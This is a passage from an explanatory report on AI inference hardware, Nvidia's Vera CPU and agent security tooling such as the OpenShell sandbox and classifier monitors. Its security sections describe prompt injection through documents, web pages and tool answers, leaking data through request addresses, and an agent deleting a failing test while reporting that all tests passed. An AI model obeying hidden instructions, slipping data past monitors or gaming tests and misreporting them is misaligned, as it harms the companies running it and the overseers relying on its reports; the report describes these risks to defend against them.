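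Separating the two stages may also help users of a busy service, because when the same processors do both jobs, one person's long prompt can hold up answers that others are already receiving. Cerebras describes a service whose typical response takes half a second while the slowest 5% take three seconds or more, and blames these delays for the difference. It cites research in which separating the stages improved the slowest response times by up to 4.5 times on agent workloads. An operator can also add GPUs when prompts get longer and CS-3 systems when answers do. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points to earlier support in DistServe, a 2024 study in which separating the stages helped a service meet its targets for both the first token and later ones.

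### The fivefold figure

Cerebras has reported a gain from splitting the work, but on a system with AMD's GPUs. On 14 November, the company switched on split processing for a shared service in its cloud that runs the open model GPT-OSS-120B. AMD Instinct GPUs took over the prefill from CS-3 systems, which had been doing both the prefill and the decode. Talpade reported five times as many tokens per megawatt as before, at the same generation speed.

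Each user's tokens therefore arrived no faster, but Cerebras could serve more users with the same electricity because its wafers no longer spent time reading prompts. The comparison was with CS-3 systems alone, so it doesn't show how the combination compares with a service that uses only GPUs. The fivefold decode speedup in the table above is a separate assumption. A customer might get that speedup by moving from ordinary GPUs to Cerebras, but it would come from the CS-3's fast memory, which was available before the partnership.

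The companies promise more throughput per megawatt from the Nvidia pairing but give no number. According to Voltgrid News, they also left out the speed, the power consumption, the names of customers and the ratio of GPUs to CS-3 systems. That ratio will largely determine the efficiency, because too few GPUs would leave the wafers idle and too many would leave GPUs idle unless the operator finds them other work.

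Besides its agreement with Nvidia, Cerebras has a similar one with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and announced another with AMD in July, which SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras and AMD partner to build the world’s fastest disaggregated AI inference* (2026) covered. Customers may eventually be able to compare different processors feeding the same decode hardware.

According to NVIDIA (2026), the version with Nvidia's GPUs is due in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026. The companies are aiming it at the "premium range" of the market, so buyers will probably pay extra for the speed. For 2027, the companies plan to use Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 systems. They are also considering NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's fast connection and could presumably shorten the cache transfer.

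### Testing the CPU separately

A company deciding whether to buy a Vera RTX Pro server needs the comparison that Martin found missing, with the same task on the same GPUs and only the CPU changed. To separate the effects of the GPUs and the CPU, the company could run the agent's tools three times: on an x86 server without using its GPUs, on an x86 server with RTX Pro 6000 cards, and on a Vera server with the same number of those cards. The GPUs account for the difference between the first two runs, and Vera accounts for most of the difference between the last two.

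A tester should be able to get closely matched machines from one manufacturer, since Supermicro lists RTX Pro systems with Intel, AMD and Vera processors. The GPUs should have the same power limit, and the machines should run the same version of the language model with the same settings. NVIDIA specifies older ConnectX and BlueField models for its x86 RTX Pro servers, so if a test reads files from remote storage, an improvement that came from the network cards could be mistaken for one from Vera. Keeping the test data on local drives avoids this problem.

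How the software was compiled can also change the result. Nvidia says tuning programs for Vera can make them up to 39% faster (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*). A fair test tunes the x86 version just as carefully. If the company uses ready-made programs that it can't recompile, it should test the versions the supplier ships.

An agent may choose different steps each time it attempts the same task, so one server could finish sooner just because its agent happened to make fewer tool calls. The company can record the tool calls from one successful run and replay them on each machine. Then it can let the agent work freely, perhaps 30 times per server, and compare the typical times and the number of correct results. It should repeat the test with as many agents running at once as it expects in normal use. Modal, a cloud company that tested Vera, found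 that Vera's advantage grew under heavy load, Coutand reported.

The gain may be modest for a company that already runs its simulations on GPUs. In the example, such a company's task takes 451 seconds. If Vera halves the time spent on ordinary tool work, the task takes 406 seconds, making it 11% faster. The company can't do the Vera run until the servers arrive in 2027, but it can do the two x86 runs now and see how many seconds of CPU work Vera could shorten.

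## Choosing between Vera and an Intel or AMD processor

A company that wants RTX Pro 6000 GPUs in an air-cooled server can already buy them with Intel or AMD processors. Waiting for Vera is therefore worthwhile only if the CPU itself brings enough benefit to justify the cost of moving software from x86 to Arm.

Nvidia argues for moving to Vera because its faster cores shorten each step an agent takes on the CPU, and its high memory bandwidth keeps those cores supplied with data when hundreds of sandboxes are busy at once.

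Some buyers will also like having one supplier for the CPU, GPUs, network cards and software libraries. If a fault appears between the CPU and a GPU, Nvidia can't pass the problem to another chipmaker. But the buyer has less room to bargain and depends more on Nvidia's plans.

Vera might also be easier to get. Agents have created "unprecedented demand" for data center CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, so a company may have to wait for a Xeon or an EPYC (AMD's server line). But the first Vera RTX Pro servers are months away, so a buyer should ask for a delivery date in writing before counting this as an advantage.

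### What independent tests found

The first outside results appeared in May on Phoronix, a website that tests hardware on Linux. Larabel (2026) ran the tests at Nvidia's headquarters for *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, which covers work such as compiling programs, Python, Java, databases and file compression. HotHardware reported that Vera was on average about 11% faster than AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P.

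Nvidia limited the tests behind those averages to the uses it designed Vera for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. In most of the tests, Vera came close to the EPYC chips without beating them, but a few very large wins, including one with the ClickHouse database, raised the average. Larabel couldn't measure power consumption.

In October, Phoronix tested two Veras together on scientific programs such as OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow, and the weather model WRF. It compared them with pairs of the EPYC 9575F, the 128-core EPYC 9755 and the Xeon 6980P. The Veras were the fastest overall and did best in programs that needed a lot of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026).

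The two Veras averaged 842 watts. Two EPYC 9755s used about as much, two EPYC 9575Fs slightly more, and the two Xeons close to 1,000 watts. Replacing the Xeons with Veras would save roughly 2% of the electricity in an eight-GPU server that draws around 7 kW. The Veras peaked at 1,044 watts, or 522 watts per CPU, which is above Vera's 450-watt maximum, so the measurement probably includes the memory and perhaps other parts.

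Nvidia claims a larger advantage for Vera, having measured 1.9 times the performance of x86 in its own OpenFOAM tests. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026) puts performance per watt at 2.4 times that of x86. Together, these figures imply that Vera used about 21% less power than the x86 processor. Phoronix's averages show a saving of about 15% against the Xeons and very little against the EPYCs, although they cover many programs rather than OpenFOAM alone.

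The most detailed results come from the University of Bristol. In *NVIDIA Vera*, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) compared a single Vera with a 96-core EPYC 9R45 and a 96-core Xeon 6975P-C, both rented from Amazon's cloud. Nvidia lent them the Vera, an engineering sample limited to 450 watts. Across six scientific applications, Vera was about 10% faster than the Xeon on average, but individual results varied widely.

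| Program | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Measures memory bandwidth | Vera 1,088 GB a second, Xeon 553, EPYC 332 |
| CP2K | Calculates forces between atoms | Vera 1.3 times as fast as the Xeon and 1.6 times as fast as the EPYC |
| WRF, ordinary steps | Forecasts weather | Vera 1.2 times as fast as the Xeon |
| CASTEP | Calculates the properties of materials | Xeon 1.6 times as fast as Vera, EPYC 1.1 times |
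| GROMACS | Simulates moving molecules | Xeon 1.65 times as fast as Vera |
| miniBUDE | Fits one molecule to another | EPYC 2.4 times as fast as Vera |

Vera lost on programs that do a lot of arithmetic on little data. Its vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, handle 128 bits at a time, while the EPYC's handle 512. This matters less in a server full of GPUs, because many such programs, including CASTEP and GROMACS, have versions that run on a GPU. It is still a reason to avoid Vera for heavy calculations that have no GPU version.

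Vera could also be slower than expected at searching a very large document index, despite its graph prefetcher. In tests with random accesses to more than 512 MB of data, Vera had the highest main-memory latency of all the chips.

Moore and colleagues also found that running two threads on each core made one program 1.9 times as fast but slowed another to 61% of its original speed, so an operator should test both settings. All the Vera results may improve as software is optimised for the chip. The Bristol tests used version 15.3 of the GCC compiler and general-purpose Arm libraries, while Larabel gives 16.1 as the first GCC version that can optimise programs for Vera.

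None of these tests covers a Vera RTX Pro server. The testers ran Vera without GPUs and at up to 450 watts, more than some air-cooled servers allow. They also timed separate programs because, as Tom's Hardware noted in October, the industry has no standard CPU test of a complete agent task. Vera came first in Tom's Hardware's own tests of Python, which many agents use for their tools.

### Which rival to compare it with

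Nvidia and AMD have each published comparisons that favour their own chips, mainly because of the rival chips they chose. In its July white paper, Nvidia compared Vera's speed per core with that of AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755. This favoured Vera because a chip with more cores has to run each one more slowly to stay within its power limit.

ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* repeated the comparison with the EPYC 9575F, which AMD tunes for speed per core. It used official results from SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of processor tests. The EPYC scored 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, and Nvidia estimates about 5.3 for Vera. By that estimate, Vera leads by 6% to 10%, whereas charts in the white paper suggested 50% or more.

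Cozma and Lam (2026), the engineers behind the chip analysis site Chips and Cheese, made similar complaints in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*. They objected that Nvidia had relabelled four ordinary SPEC tests as "agentic benchmarks", but they rated the Vera core highly and thought the chip didn't need the relabelling.

AMD says its current EPYC chips beat Vera by 2.37 times on agent work, according to a headline quoted in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. AMD estimated Vera's performance by multiplying results from Nvidia's older Grace by 1.63, the average gain in Phoronix's May tests, instead of measuring Vera itself. That estimate is rough, because Vera's gain over Grace in the Bristol applications ranged from 1.43 times in CASTEP to 2.2 times in OpenFOAM.

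AMD also compares whole racks, using an EPYC 9965 with 192 cores. That chip has 2.18 times as many cores as Vera, which could explain most of the 2.37 figure. The EPYC may well suit a company that wants to run as many sandboxes as possible in a rack and doesn't mind if each one is slower.

The rival chips in these tests will be out of date by the time Vera RTX Pro servers arrive. The EPYC chips date from 2024. AMD's next generation, Venice, has up to 256 cores, and Intel's Clearwater Forest has up to 288 smaller ones. ServeTheHome found that Clearwater Forest does well on total throughput, but its cores are in a slower class and it may not beat AMD's 2024 EPYC 9965. Intel's closer competitor is Diamond Rapids, which had not been released when ServeTheHome wrote. In November, Moore and colleagues named Venice and Diamond Rapids as the comparisons to run next. A company ordering in 2027 should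 ask for results against those chips.

### Nvidia's place in the CPU market

Nvidia's CPU sales matter to buyers because software suppliers put more effort into processors that many of their customers own. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company expected $20 billion of CPU revenue this year. In November she said that revenue could "more than double" next year, which would mean over $40 billion. Martin compared the $20 billion with a projected $27.1 billion of data center revenue for Intel in 2026.

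The two numbers measure different things. Intel's covers everything its data center business sells, which is mostly CPUs, and depends on a forecast for the fourth quarter. Nvidia's covers only CPUs, and its financial year ends in late January. If Nvidia's number includes the CPUs inside GPU racks, it overstates how often customers have picked Nvidia over Intel, because someone who buys a Vera Rubin NVL72 gets 36 Veras with it and has no x86 option in that rack.

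Sales of servers without GPUs are better evidence of demand for the CPU itself. Nvidia said in July that it had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of such servers with Grace (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*). *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* (Liang, 2026) argues that Nvidia still needs cloud companies to adopt Vera on a large scale before it can challenge Intel and AMD. Some of those companies are also competitors, since Amazon and Google design their own CPUs (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD*). Their chips use Arm, as Vera does, so a supplier that has adapted its program for Amazon's chips has done most of the work needed to run it on Vera.

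Nvidia also agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to build custom x86 CPUs for Nvidia's data center systems. Nvidia's GPUs continue to go into machines with ordinary Intel chips. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reports that Oracle plans clusters that pair Rubin GPUs with Xeon 6 processors. A company that wants Nvidia's platform but can't leave x86 may want to ask Nvidia when the custom chips will be available, and in which servers.

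### Standards built on x86

C.R. Howdyshell runs Advizex, an Ohio company that installs Nvidia systems for businesses. He told Martin that many of his customers are new to Arm and comfortable with x86. Large companies "set up standards, they live by the standards", he said, and switch only when a replacement is proven. He expects Vera to qualify eventually but called the change "a heavier lift initially". He thinks the first customers will be companies that want to be seen as early adopters, drawn by performance, value for money and availability.

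This is one man's judgement, but his caution is somewhat more credible because he would profit from selling these servers. There are practical reasons for the standards he describes. A company may have one approved operating system image for all its servers, a stock of spare parts, a support contract and staff who can diagnose an x86 machine at night. If it adds a single Arm server, it has to maintain an Arm equivalent of each.

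A company can estimate the benefit of moving to Vera before it spends anything on the move. In the earlier example, Vera saved 45 seconds of a 451-second task. At 200 such tasks a day, it would save two and a half hours of agent time daily, much of it while nobody is waiting. If the move took two engineers three months, the company would recover the cost only if it ran far more than 200 tasks a day or had people waiting on each result.

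### A migration check

If the estimate looks good, the company can start checking its software now, well before the servers go on sale.

The first step is to list everything that runs on the present machines. Besides the agent and its tools, this includes backup, security monitoring, the licence manager and the libraries that each program loads. Staff who write the list from memory usually miss something. For example, they may forget a small converter that a former colleague wrote to turn old test reports into text, and the bracket agent then fails the first time it needs one of those reports. Keeping a log of every program used over at least a month, including the month-end jobs, catches most of these omissions.

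The next step is to find out which programs have Arm versions. Larabel expected Vera to work with the Arm editions of common Linux systems such as Ubuntu and Fedora, and much open-source software is already available for them. But a supplier that says its program supports Arm may have a version for Apple laptops and none for Linux servers, or may have adapted the main program without its plug-ins. A container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, will normally stop with an error as soon as it starts on Vera if it was built only for x86. Python runs on Arm, but some of its add-on packages contain compiled code and need their own Arm versions.

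Recompiling the rest can fail too. Code that contains x86-specific instructions won't compile until someone rewrites those parts. Other problems are harder to spot because they appear only when the program runs. Arm processors may reorder memory operations more freely than x86 ones, so a program with a hidden timing bug between two threads can work for years on a Xeon and then fail once a week on Vera. The recommended setting for Vera also divides memory into 64 KB pages, and a program that assumes the 4 KB pages normal on x86 can crash.

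A recompiled simulation may also give slightly different last digits, because the compiler arranges the arithmetic differently. The engineers should decide how large a difference they will accept before the new server is installed.

Some programs will have no Arm version and no available source code. If the simulation program is one of them, the company can look for a replacement or leave it on an x86 server and let the agent call it over the network. Sending a 2 GB input over a 10-gigabit connection adds as little as 1.6 seconds. But the simulation then can't use the new server's GPUs, which may remove the main reason for buying the server.

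Software licences can also affect the comparison. If a supplier charges $200 per core per year, licences cost $35,200 a year for two Veras, which have 176 cores, and $25,600 for two EPYC 9575Fs, which have 128. The extra cores are worth paying for only if the company keeps them busy. Some contracts limit support to hardware the supplier has certified, so even if a program runs well on Vera, the company may get no help when it breaks.

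Drivers are worth checking separately, especially those for storage systems and older expansion cards. Larabel reported in May that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had the main drivers for Vera from version 7.1. He tested with a kernel that included Nvidia's patches, and some power-management code was still being added to the standard version. A company that standardised on an older Linux release may find that its approved image lacks something Vera needs. It would then have to make an exception to its rules or wait a long time.

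The company can start a pilot before the new servers exist. It can rent any Arm machine to check whether its programs run and give correct results. Roach reports that Vera without GPUs has been generally available in Oracle's cloud since October, so the company can also time the tools that stay on the CPU. It will need to wait for a Vera RTX Pro server to test the complete agent.

Pilots often succeed because the team chose easy work. This one should include the program most likely to cause trouble, the normal number of agents running at once, and the staff who will maintain the server. The company should also write down in advance what result would make it stay with x86, because a team that has spent three months on the pilot will otherwise tend to find reasons to continue.

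Finally, the company needs somewhere to run its work if it can't use Vera. The simplest fallback is to keep some of the old x86 servers and continue building every program for both instruction sets. Administrators can normally move a virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer, between servers while it runs, but they can't move one from Arm to x86 like this. If the only Vera server fails, the staff have to start separate x86 versions of everything on it. After six months of updates to the Arm version alone, the x86 version may no longer read the current files, or its licence may have expired. Switching the agent back to x86 for a day every few months would reveal these problems while the Vera server is still working.

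## Setting limits on what an agent may do

An agent that can edit files and use the network can delete the wrong files or send them to a stranger. The model may make a mistake, or it may follow instructions that someone hid in a document or web page, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Instructions to be careful help only if the model follows them. OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source sandbox, limits what the agent's programs can reach, regardless of what the model writes.

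OpenShell runs on ordinary Linux machines and Macs and works with coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, according to NVIDIA's developer guide. A company can therefore try out its rules on a laptop, without a Vera RTX Pro server, before it decides on hardware.

### Following one request

Suppose the company from the bracket example also has a coding agent that maintains its stress-calculation program. A colleague has reported a bug on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and the agent needs to read the report.

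The agent runs in a sandbox whose limits the Linux kernel enforces. One kernel feature, Landlock, restricts which folders the agent can open. Another, seccomp, blocks dangerous requests to the operating system, such as attempts to gain administrator rights. A third gives the sandbox an isolated network. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the file and network limits also apply to any program the agent writes or starts, so the agent can't escape them by generating a new script.

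To read the bug report, the agent starts GitHub's command-line program, gh, which tries to connect to GitHub. The connection has to go through the supervisor, the part of OpenShell that checks outgoing requests. The supervisor identifies the program and the destination, decrypts the request and checks whether it would read or write data. If the rules let gh read from GitHub but not write to it, the request for the bug report goes through, but an attempt to create a new repository fails.

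GitHub also requires a secret key, which the agent never holds. The gh program sends a placeholder, and the supervisor replaces it with the real key once the request has passed the checks. The supervisor also checks that the key belongs to the request's destination, as NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* explains, so an agent can't obtain the GitHub key by sending the placeholder to another website. Similarly, the agent sends language model requests to a fixed internal address, and the supervisor forwards them to whichever model the company has chosen.

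Nvidia's developer guide places the supervisor inside each sandbox, where it starts the agent as a restricted process, but in October NVIDIA (2026) wrote that the supervisor runs "completely separate to the sandbox". The location matters because the supervisor handles the real keys. If it shares a container with the agent, only the kernel's restrictions separate the two, and a flaw in the kernel could expose the keys. A company should check which arrangement its version uses.

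The gateway creates and removes all the sandboxes, stores their policies and sends changes to the supervisors. If a supervisor can't get an update, it keeps using the last rules that worked. Network rules and the choice of model can change while an agent is working, but changing file or process rules requires starting a new sandbox.

### Comparing a policy with a ceiling

A large company may let each team write its own policies but set limits that no policy can exceed, such as a ban on coding agents writing to a customer database. OpenShell's policy prover checks whether a policy stays within those limits.

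Trying out a few requests isn't enough, because a rule that covers every address ending in the company's domain name covers more addresses than anyone can test. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) makes this argument for a similar tool, adding that an AI agent asked to write a policy may fit it to the existing tests and get other cases wrong. A prover instead treats the request as an unknown, r, and looks for a solution to

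the policy allows r, and the ceiling forbids r

If it can show that no solution exists, the policy stays within the ceiling. If it finds one, it returns that request to show the reviewer an example of what the policy would wrongly allow.

The proof compares one set of written rules with another. If the ceiling is too generous, a dangerous policy will pass.

The prover also helps when an agent needs a website that nobody anticipated. According to Red Hat, the Linux company owned by IBM, when OpenShell's supervisor blocks a connection, it reports to the agent which rule is missing. The agent can then propose a narrow new rule, which a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects.

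Companies can also have low-risk proposals approved automatically. The prover then asks whether the new rule would

- reach special network addresses, such as those where cloud machines look up their own settings and credentials;
- let traffic that the supervisor can't inspect reach a site for which the agent has a key;
- let a program use a key at a new destination;
- allow a new type of request, such as writing or deleting, where the program already uses a key.

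If all four answers are no and the check produces no other security notes, the rule takes effect without human approval. Three of the four questions concern keys. A proposal to contact an ordinary public website that needs no key could apparently pass, and the agent could then send confidential code there. A company whose agents handle such code should probably still require human approval.

### What the BlueField-4 hardware adds

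An attacker who takes over the server's operating system could switch off OpenShell's controls. Nvidia offers a hardware layer for this case. It presented the layer and OpenShell together in September as the Open Agent Safety Platform (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*).

Nvidia's Sentry software runs on the BlueField-4 DPU, separately from the server's main operating system, and examines network requests and selected parts of the server's memory. Because of this separation, it can keep working after an attacker has compromised the server, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026).

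NVIDIA says this layer can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. That limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Over a 10-gigabit connection, an agent can send 12.5 MB in 10 milliseconds, which is enough for a large password file or the source code of many programs.

The hardware is optional, and Sentry isn't due until early 2027. Giga Computing's Vera server, with its older BlueField-3, may not be able to run Sentry.

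### A policy for one repository

The coding agent's job is to edit and test one repository (the folder that holds a program's code and its history), and it should have access to nothing else. In plain words, its policy would look like this.

| Rule | Setting | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can edit | The repository and a temporary folder | No |
| Files it can only read | Compiler, Python and system libraries | No |
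| All other files | No access | No |
| User account | An ordinary account without administrator rights | No |
| Network destinations | None | Yes |
| Language model | A model on the company's own server | Yes |

The agent has no network destinations, so it can't read the bug report from GitHub. A staff member copies the report and the repository into the sandbox and later takes out the changed files. The packages the tests need must also be in the sandbox from the start.

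The last row is easy to get wrong. An agent that uses a model in someone else's data center sends parts of the code there with every prompt, even if its list of network destinations is empty. The code stays inside the company only if the company runs the model itself.

Many teams will find this policy too strict and allow a few connections, which OpenShell can grant to individual programs. In an example from NVIDIA, the package installer pip can reach the public index of Python packages but not GitHub, and the coding agent can reach GitHub but not the index. An administrator should be wary of giving network access to Python itself, because OpenShell recognises a program by its location on the disk, and every script the agent runs with Python would get the same access.

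OpenShell's read-only preset allows GET requests, which ask a website for data, and blocks POST requests, which usually send data. But Git, the program that copies repositories, uses a POST request for ordinary downloads, so the preset would block them. Nvidia's documentation includes a rule that allows this one kind of POST request. Uploads use a different address and remain blocked.

A read-only rule doesn't stop every leak. An agent can put stolen text into the address of a page it requests, and whoever runs that website can read the text in their records. Nvidia warns of a similar problem with rules that cover many addresses, because even looking up an address can carry a few characters of data to an outsider. Listing the exact addresses the company trusts is safer.

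### Decisions for the administrator

The administrator also has to decide what happens when OpenShell can't enforce a rule. By default, if the machine's kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without the file restrictions. Under the stricter setting, the sandbox won't start in that case, or if any folder in the policy is missing. This will frustrate people during setup, but a company that relies on the file rules should use the stricter setting.

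For a destination on the approved list, the administrator can either block forbidden requests or only record them. Recording is useful in a trial with harmless data because it shows what the agent needs without interrupting it, but someone has to remember to switch to blocking afterward.

OpenShell can also run an agent in either a container or a virtual machine. Containers start quickly but share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw could let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier and makes it a sensible choice for an agent that runs code from unknown sources.

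If developers can approve an agent's proposed rule changes while they wait for it, they will often do so for convenience. One solution is to let developers approve changes below the ceiling and leave changes to the ceiling itself to the security staff.

Before relying on the policy, the administrator should test whether the agent can get around it. In the example, this means asking the agent to open a neighbouring folder and connect to an outside website, then checking that both attempts failed and that the network attempt appears in the log.

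### What the log should record

NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* lists the events that OpenShell records, including network and web requests, program starts and stops, remote logins, configuration changes and decisions on proposed rules. A typical entry for a blocked connection gives the time, the program, the destination and the reason. Docker sells its own sandbox controls, and its *Audit logging* says they also record who triggered each check and which rule matched. Both details are useful in an investigation, as is the version of the policy in force at the time.

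Red Hat says OpenShell marks automatically approved rules in the log, so a company can review them every week even if nobody looked at them when they took effect.

The log should include permitted actions as well as blocked ones, because if an agent misuses access it's supposed to have, all its requests will appear as allowed. OpenShell keeps short entries by default, but an administrator has to turn on full records and their export to a central system. Both are worth turning on, because an attacker who controls the server could alter logs stored there.

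OpenShell can also pass on traces of the agent's model calls and tool use. These come from the agent itself, and a compromised agent could send false ones, so the supervisor's own records are better evidence.

Such logs quickly become too long for people to read. After a recent intrusion at Hugging Face, the company used the open model GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. It ran the model on its own machines because closed AI tools could not tell defenders from attackers and had refused the forensic work. A company may want to prepare a suitable model in advance.

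### Is OpenShell still a preview?

NVIDIA called OpenShell "alpha software" for "one developer, one environment, one gateway" on the download page for its Python package. An earlier NVIDIA blog post described it as an early preview. Red Hat includes version 0.0.85 in OpenShift AI 3.5 as a Developer Preview, with a more advanced Tech Preview to follow in version 3.6.

On 10 November, Nvidia gave the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that looks after widely used data center software. CNCF (2026) accepted it at its "Sandbox" level, the entry level for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production". The name is unrelated to sandboxes for agents.

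Barkley (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that hundreds of organisations "have put OpenShell to use", but doesn't say how many use it for real work rather than tests. The donation should make the project less dependent on Nvidia, because the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will now govern it together.

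The main cost lies outside the price of the software. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) said in October that the cost and management effort of Nvidia's full design looked considerable, even though most of its components were familiar and Microsoft and Red Hat had published templates for their own products.

### What the adopters have done

Nvidia's December list of adopters covers companies at very different stages. CrowdStrike (2026), which is on the list, announced in March that its security software would connect to OpenShell to monitor prompts, answers and agents' actions. By October, it had begun connecting one product, Falcon Guardian, and only planned the link to Sentry. So Nvidia can use "adopted" for a company that has started work on an integration.

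| Company | What it has done | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat (owned by IBM) | Included OpenShell in OpenShift AI 3.5 | Shipped, as a Developer Preview |
| ServiceNow | Uses OpenShell for Arc, its personal agent for office staff | In use, according to 杨 |
| Anthropic | Is connecting OpenShell to the version of Claude Managed Agents that customers host themselves | Integrating |
| CrowdStrike | Is connecting Falcon Guardian; plans a link to Sentry | Integrating |
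| Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, Skild AI | On Nvidia's list of adopters | Announced |

The Anthropic and ServiceNow entries come from 杨, who names Anthropic as one of the companies working with Nvidia on OpenShell. Anthropic isn't among the ten companies in Nvidia's summary of adopters. Companies in the last row may be further along than "announced", but being listed doesn't show that. A customer of Databricks or Palantir would need to ask which product contains OpenShell, whether it is on by default and who supports it.

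### Models that judge an agent's actions

A policy can stop the coding agent from connecting to GitHub, but it can't distinguish a sensible edit to the stress calculation from a bad one. Security companies therefore add a second layer, in which another AI model classifies the agent's planned actions as acceptable or suspicious.

Red Hat combines OpenShell with NeMo Guardrails, software that checks an agent's work at five stages, from the user's input to the final output. The software also checks each tool call before and after it runs. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to delete the test files, the sandbox would allow the deletion because the agent may edit that folder. A model that compares the deletion with the user's request might detect the mismatch.

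A network rule produces the same result for the same request every time, so a company can show an auditor that it blocked access to a certain database. A classifier produces a probability, and cleverly worded text may get past it. Red Hat says banks and telecom companies want the firmer guarantee of network rules for this reason, but it recommends using both kinds of control.

Companies could use Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Decision for quick judgements of this kind. It has 8 billion weights and can pass difficult cases to a larger model or a person, 杨 reports.

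### The 20-fold claim for Groq 3 LPX

Checking each action before the agent takes it slows the agent down, but checking afterwards may be too late to stop it from deleting a file, for example. Nvidia is promoting Groq 3 LPX as a way to make advance checks fast enough. The system uses language processing units, chips whose technology Nvidia acquired from Groq.

NVIDIA says CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI have seen their safety and security models run up to 20 times as fast as on "existing systems", which its summary doesn't identify. 杨 reports the speedup more narrowly, as applying to input processing, or prefill, by security decision models. The summary also links to a Fortinet post on how that company plans to use the hardware, which suggests that Fortinet, at least, was still preparing to use it.

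Faster reading is useful here because a classifier reads much more than it writes. It may read the user's request, the agent's recent steps and the proposed action to produce one word. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a check takes 200 milliseconds to read its input and 50 milliseconds for everything else. Reading 20 times as fast cuts the total from 250 to 60 milliseconds, making the check about four times as fast.

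Over 30 tool calls, the saving is 5.7 seconds, which hardly matters in a ten-minute task. An agent that makes 300 quick edits would wait 18 seconds instead of 75. The difference matters more to a company that checks traffic from thousands of agents at once, because slow checks would form a queue.

None of this shows how often the classifier is right, and running the same model on a chip 20 times as fast would not make it more accurate. If a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, a classifier that caught 90% of harmful actions and flagged 1% of harmless ones would catch nine harmful actions, miss one and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, the reviews would take about 34 hours of staff time a day.

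Faster hardware can improve accuracy indirectly. If the company is willing to wait 250 milliseconds, faster hardware may let it use a larger model or give the classifier more context within that time. To find out whether that helps, the company should add staged harmful actions to its own logs, replay them on both systems, and count the harmful actions missed and the false alarms on each. It also has to decide what happens when a check takes too long. Allowing the action lets the agent keep working but gives an attacker a reason to overload the classifier.

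### Testing the model with Model Risk Bench

A company can also try to choose a model that is less likely to misbehave. Nvidia's Model Risk Bench is a set of tools for measuring a model's risks in cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and its interaction with people. 杨 reports that Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face, the research organisation MITRE and the data company Scale AI contributed to it, along with partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia set up that alliance with more than 100 other organisations to share open security tools.

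Nvidia's intended use is to test a model, train it further on its weak points and test it again. The company should keep some test questions out of the training, because a model trained on the exact questions can score better without being safer. It should also repeat the tests in every area, since training a model to protect data may make it refuse harmless requests or get worse at its job.

Most companies won't train models, but they can use the results to decide what access to give each model. If the best coding model does badly on data protection, it may still be suitable for the sandbox with no network connection but a poor choice for answering customers' emails. A model with a better data protection score could answer those.

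A good score for the model doesn't show that the whole agent is safe. NVIDIA argues that safety depends on the "full agent stack", including permissions, logs and the software that connects the model to its tools. The same model could behave well in a test that gives it no tools and then follow a hidden instruction in a customer's email. So the company should also test the complete agent in its sandbox, with the permissions it will have at work.

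### Harm through permitted access

An agent can follow every rule and still do harm. OpenShell allows the coding agent in the example to edit its repository but does not distinguish good edits from bad ones, so the agent could introduce an error into the stress calculation, or delete a failing test and report that all tests passed.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and post to a public support forum can publish those records. The prover would catch this only if someone had written a ceiling that prohibits the combination.

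Another gap involves tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. OpenShell checks the agent's requests to these tools against its policy but doesn't currently check their answers, so the model will read any hidden instruction they contain. The sandbox limits what the agent can do next, which is a good reason to give agents that read text from outsiders as few permissions as possible.

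The best remaining protection for the coding agent is to have a second person, or at least a separate set of tests that the agent can't edit, check each change before it enters the company's program. For an agent that sends payments or emails, the equivalent is to limit the amounts or recipients and have a person approve anything outside those limits. A reviewer who gets 200 changes a day will soon start approving them unread, so the company may have to have its agents do less than they could so that people can keep up.

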